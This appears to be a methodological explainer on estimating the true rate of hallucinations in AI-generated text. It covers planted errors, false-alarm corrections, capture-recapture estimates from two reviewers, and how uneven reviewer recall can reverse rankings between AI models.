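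AI assistants misled people in the experiments described earlier, and they can do the same in a re-check. In one method that Subbiah and colleagues tried, GPT-4 suggested possible errors before people judged a summary. For one summary, it made three suggestions, all wrong. People rejected two but accepted the third, that the summary was wrong to call a character the victim of a curse.

A few such mistakes would noticeably change the DeFacto result. Excluding 88 undecided summaries, the researchers judged 412 and labeled 128 of them faulty. If they found every faulty summary but also accepted a wrong suggestion for one in ten of the sound ones, about 32 of the 128 would be false alarms. The share of faulty summaries would then fall from 31% to 23%, which is still high.

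As precautions, the researchers dropped doubtful cases and had two people independently judge GPT-4o's suggestions for 150 summaries. The two agreed 88% of the time, but they saw the same suggestions, so both could have accepted a persuasive but mistaken one.

Nahum and colleagues guarded better against persuasion by hiding both the original label and the AI's from their two experts. Where the two labels disagreed, the experts sided with the original slightly more than half the time, so they clearly weren't just following the AI. However, the experts reviewed only these disagreements, so any error that both the labellers and the AI had missed stayed in the data.

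Yu and colleagues also reviewed only disagreements, but they checked a random sample of 70 answers on which the AI and the original labels agreed. At most one of the 70 labels was wrong. Because the sample was small, the true share of wrong labels could still be around 7%, or about 80 of the 1,129 answers they left alone.

Combining several labeling methods would miss fewer errors. Subbiah and colleagues compared labels from freelance annotators, experts and people given AI suggestions, and found that each method caught real errors the others missed. The experts rejected only 11 of the 21 summaries whose errors the freelancers had found hard to spot, while the people given AI suggestions rejected 16. The final labels combined all three sets after a manual review.

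Researchers could also directly measure how often reviewers are persuaded to accept false suggestions by mixing made-up error reports into the AI's suggestions. If reviewers accepted 5 of 100 made-up reports, researchers could estimate how many of the confirmed errors to doubt. The made-up reports would need to be as convincing as the AI's own mistaken suggestions, which researchers could collect from an earlier round of checking.

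## How can a hallucination count be corrected for missed errors?

Researchers can correct a hallucination count if they know how often reviewers catch errors and how often they flag correct claims as errors. The arithmetic is simple, but finding rates that apply to the text in question is much harder, and using the wrong rates can make the corrected count less accurate than the original.

### Dividing by the catch rate

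Suppose the first reviewer from the start of the report, who caught 24 of 40 planted errors, also found 30 natural ones. If she catches both kinds equally often, those 30 are 60% of the natural errors, so the text had about 50 and she missed 20. In general, if she finds s of S planted errors and n natural ones, then

estimated natural errors = n × S/s

Software engineers call this error seeding. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to internal memos by H. D. Mills.

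Forty planted errors give only a rough idea of her recall. The 95% interval, by a standard method called Wilson's, runs from about 45% to 74%. Dividing 30 by each of those figures gives a total between 41 and 67. Even that range is too narrow, because it ignores luck with the natural errors, of which she might have happened to find more or fewer than usual. The 1977 report has a method that allows for both kinds of luck, and it gives a range of about 37 to 74. (Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, also worked out confidence limits for Mills's method.)

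If the reviewer finds no natural errors, the formula gives an estimate of zero, which is too optimistic. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would miss all three errors in a report about 6% of the time, so a report in which she finds nothing could still contain two or three.

### What if the planted errors are easier?

The estimate depends on her catching planted and natural errors equally often. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, states the condition for software: the discovery rate for planted faults measures the effectiveness of testing only if those faults are representative of the actual ones. As the studies of planting showed, natural errors can be easier or harder. Here is how much that matters if she catches 60% of the planted errors and finds 30 natural ones:

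| Her recall on natural errors | True number of natural errors | Estimate from planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75 | 50 |
| 60% | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 37.5 | 50 |

The estimate is a third too low in the top row and a third too high in the bottom one. Planting more errors of the same kind would narrow the interval around 50 without correcting the estimate, so the wrong answer would look more certain.

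Errors don't all have to be equally hard to find, as long as the planted ones have the same mix of difficulty as the natural ones. The 1977 report gives an example of a program with 2,000 bugs, 100 of them planted. Both among the planted bugs and overall, 60% are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard. A tester finds 580 bugs, none of them hard, and 29 of the 580 are planted. The estimated total is 580 × 100/29 = 2,000, which matches the true total. Missing the hard bugs doesn't bias the estimate, because it lowers the catch rate equally for planted and original bugs.

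Researchers usually don't know the natural mix of errors in AI reports, though, so they can't copy it. They can instead correct the count for each type of error separately. Suppose the 40 planted errors are 20 wrong dates and 20 overstatements, and the reviewer catches 18 of the wrong dates and 6 of the overstatements. The 30 natural errors she finds are 18 wrong dates and 12 overstatements.

- Wrong dates: 18 × 20/18 = 20
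- Overstatements: 12 × 20/6 = 40

The total is 60 instead of 50. The single correction was too low because overstatements made up two thirds of the natural errors but only half of the planted ones.

But separate corrections need more planted errors. She caught 6 of the 20 planted overstatements, so her recall on this type could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, and the report could contain between 23 and 82 overstatements. If she had caught none, the formula would divide by zero. It also can't correct for a type of natural error that nobody planted.

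### Correcting for false alarms

The calculation so far assumes that someone has confirmed all 30 natural errors are real. Without that confirmation, the count can include false alarms. If the reviewer also flags 8 correct claims, dividing all 38 flags by the 60% catch rate gives an estimate of 63 errors instead of 50.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate, and explained how to adjust it. For claims in a text, the adjustment starts from the two ways in which a claim can get a flag. It can be false and caught, or true and wrongly flagged:

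observed rate = recall × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, a reviewer with a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2% flags 60 of the false claims and 18 of the 900 true ones. Her observed rate is 7.8%, and the formula gives (7.8 − 2)/(60 − 2), which is the true rate of 10%. The formula is useless if her recall equals her false alarm rate, because she then flags the same share of claims however many are false.

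Her raw count can also be too high. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were false, she would flag 6 of those and about 20 true ones, so her observed rate would be 2.6% when the true rate is 1%. With her catch and false-alarm rates, she overcounts errors when fewer than about 5% of claims are false and undercounts them when more are. At about 5%, her misses and false alarms cancel out, so the count is right even though many of her flags are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge's mistakes partly cancelled out in the same way. It made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, so its rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

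#### Small mistakes in the false alarm rate

When errors are rare, most claims are true, and the correction becomes very sensitive to the false alarm rate. Suppose the reviewer flags 7.8% of claims and we are sure that her recall is 60%:

| Assumed false alarm rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% |
| 2% | 10.0% |
| 4% | 6.8% |
| 8% | −0.4% |

A negative error rate is impossible, so if the correction produces one, the assumed rates must be wrong or the sample too small. The notes to Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, make the same point about rates below zero or above one. In the study of AI recommenders, three of the four corrected figures for one catalogue of films came out below zero. The researchers had only three hand-labelled examples from which to estimate one of the judge's two error rates.

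*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for an interval that includes the uncertainty in the reviewer's recall and false alarm rate as well as in the count. If her recall comes from 40 planted errors and her false alarm rate from 400 verified claims, the interval around 10% runs from about 6% to 15%. If the false alarm rate comes from 50 verified claims, one of which she wrongly flagged, the interval runs from 0% to about 17%. Researchers should therefore budget for verifying correct claims as well as for planting errors. In this example, if both cost the same, the best split is roughly five verified claims for every two planted errors.

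#### Do the rates carry over?

Lee and colleagues' method for correcting the verdicts of AI judges works even if errors are more common in the test set than in the set used to measure the judge's rates, as long as those rates stay the same. Constant rates are plausible for an AI judge that gets the same prompt both times, but less so for people, who tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

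In the earlier prevalence example, the reviewer's recall fell from 88% to 30%, and her false alarm rate from 12% to 0.2%, when the share of faulty answers fell from 50% to 2%. At 2%, she would flag about 8 answers in 1,000. If researchers corrected that count with the 88% and 12% rates, they would get an error rate of about −15%. That result is clearly impossible, but a smaller mismatch between the rates used in the correction and the reviewer's actual rates would produce a wrong number that looks believable.

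Rates also have to use the same unit as the count. The reviewer described earlier catches 20% of individual errors but at least one error in 89% of texts with ten. If she finds two errors in such a text, dividing by 89% instead of 20% gives an estimate of 2.2 errors instead of 10. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an AI judge that monitors transactions handled by AI agents, had a similar mismatch. The researchers knew roughly what share of defect patterns the judge recognised, but the formula required the share of faulty turns in a conversation. The paper therefore presents its finding, that defects were three to six times as common as the judge's flags indicated, as a rough illustration. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the 23 defects that people had confirmed.

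Another problem arises when researchers measure an AI judge's rates against human labels, which Lee and colleagues treat as the truth. Suppose 10% of claims are wrong, and the people labeling them have a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2%. They would flag 7.8% of the claims, so even a perfect correction of the AI judge would give an error rate of 7.8%. To get 10%, researchers would have to correct for the people's mistakes too.

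### Can two reviewers replace planted errors?

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate the number of missed errors without using planted ones. Suppose one finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, which suggests a recall of 60%. If her 24 errors are 60% of the total, the text has about 40. Together, the two found 36 different errors, which leaves about 4 that neither noticed.

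Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, using a formula called the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and see what share of the next catch has tags. Polya (1976) derived the same formula for misprints in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, and Klazar (2025) calls it a conjuring trick in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. Cut-the-Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces the estimate to a 1949 paper by Deming and Chandra Sekhar. Demographers use the method to estimate numbers of vital events, such as births and deaths.

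Pólya's derivation is short. Suppose a text has M errors, and the reviewers catch each one with probabilities p and q. On average, the first finds A = Mp errors and the second finds B = Mq. If their chances are independent, they share C = Mpq. Then

A × B/C = (Mp × Mq)/(Mpq) = M

The reviewers don't have to be equally good, since p and q can differ. But every error they list must be real. If each reviewer in the example also had 8 false alarms, all on different claims, the estimate would be 38 × 32/18, or about 68 errors instead of 40.

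#### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula also assumes that each reviewer has the same chance of catching every error. As Cook points out in a discussion of software bugs, this is the most doubtful assumption.

Take a text with 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones. Each of two reviewers catches 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, independently. On average, each finds 18 easy errors and 2 hard ones, for a total of 20. They share 16.2 easy errors and 0.2 hard ones, or 16.4 in all. The estimate is

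20 × 20/16.4 ≈ 24

The true number is 40. The reviewers found 23.6 different errors between them, so the formula implies that they missed fewer than one, when they missed more than 16. The estimate is too low because both reviewers found the easy errors, which made their lists overlap heavily, and more overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many errors remain. The 95% interval would also exclude the true number, since its upper limit would be about 29.

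The size of the shortfall depends on how much the errors differ in difficulty. If r and v are again the average recall and the variance in catch rates between errors, the estimate is, on average, roughly the true number multiplied by

r²/(r² + v)

The estimate would be about 15% too low with a recall of 60% and the standard deviation of 25 percentage points assumed earlier for errors in replies to patients.

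The estimate can also be too high. Two testers with different techniques may find few of the same errors because they are, as the 1977 report puts it, "fishing in different waters". Suppose an engineer catches 90% of one set of 20 errors and 10% of another 20, and an accountant does the reverse. On average, each finds 20 errors but they share only 3.6, so the estimate is about 111 errors instead of 40. Together they find about 36 of the 40, but they shouldn't use their overlap to estimate how many are left.

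Cook suggests that errors of the same kind may be equally hard to find. If so, the reviewers could apply the formula to each kind separately. In the example with easy and hard errors, this would give the right answer, 20 of each, if every count equaled its average. But two reviewers who each catch 10% of the hard errors would catch none of the same ones 82% of the time, and the formula would again divide by zero. A common fix, which the 1977 report also uses, is to add one to each of the three counts and subtract one from the result. This avoids the division by zero but doesn't provide the missing information.

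More reviewers may help. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested many versions of this method on data from real software inspections and examined how the number of inspectors affected accuracy. Planting a few errors of each kind would also be a useful check. If both reviewers miss nearly all the planted overstatements, a large overlap in their lists doesn't show that the text contains few overstatements.

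### Can missed errors reverse a ranking?

People often care more about which of two AI models makes fewer mistakes than about either model's exact error rate. This comparison can be wrong if reviewers miss more of one model's errors than the other's, as with the more fluent model discussed earlier.

Suppose 10% of model A's claims are false and reviewers catch 70% of those, while 12% of model B's claims are false and reviewers catch 50%. For simplicity, assume reviewers never flag a true claim as false.

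| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 12% |
| Recall | 70% | 50% |
| Error rate counted | 7% | 6% |
| Corrected with a shared recall of 60% | 11.7% | 10% |
| Corrected with each model's own recall | 10% | 12% |

The raw count ranks the worse model first. Dividing both counts by the same 60% keeps the wrong order and widens the apparent gap. The ranking reverses whenever the recall ratio (here 70/50, or 1.4) exceeds the ratio of true error rates (12/10, or 1.2). When two models have nearly equal error rates, even a slight difference in recall can reverse their ranking.

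Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data, with AI judges in place of people. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. For each judge and model, he measured the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as recall minus false alarm rate, so 0 means no ability and 1 means perfect:

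| Subject | Judge | Judging Gemma 3 | Judging Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one set of rates, one comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. The correction divides by the figures in the table, so any mismatch between the models matters more when those figures are small. In his simulations, using the same rates for both models could be worse than not correcting the scores.

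Correcting each model with its own rates avoids that bias but needs a lot of data. If researchers checked 1,000 claims from each of models A and B and planted 40 errors for each, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points between the models' hallucination rates would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about eight times as many claims and planted errors.

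### What to report beside the count

Readers can't correct a hallucination count themselves unless the researchers publish how well the reviewers did. Here is what that could look like for the 1,000 claims above, with invented details:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 78 of 1,000, unconfirmed |
| Recall by type of error | Wrong dates 18 of 20, overstatements 6 of 20 |
| Recall by length of text | Under 1,000 words 14 of 20, longer texts 10 of 20 |
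| False alarm rate | 8 of 400 verified claims |
| Reviewing time | 3 minutes per claim, with web search |
| Corrected error rate | 10%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 15% |

If four fifths of the errors in a reader's own texts are overstatements, the study's recall figures for each error type imply that its reviewers would catch about 42% of all the errors, not 60%. Someone whose reports are longer than the study's can use its recall figures by length to adjust the estimate in the same way. Reviewing time also matters, because a company that allows 45 seconds per claim can't assume the same recall. Comparing models requires a separate recall and false alarm rate for each one.

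The interval in the example is calculated as if every claim were independent. If a few texts contain most of the errors, or some reviewers are much better than others, the true uncertainty is larger. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to allow for this. The researchers used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, and corrected its count for its errors. To get an interval, they drew 82 papers at random from their 82, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and randomly varied the judge's error rates. They did this 10,000 times, recalculating the corrected figure each time, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the results. A study of human reviewers could redraw the reviewers as well as the texts.

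Researchers should also report recall as counts. "6 of 20" and "300 of 1,000" are both 30%, but only the second is a large enough sample to estimate reliably how many overstatements the reviewers missed.
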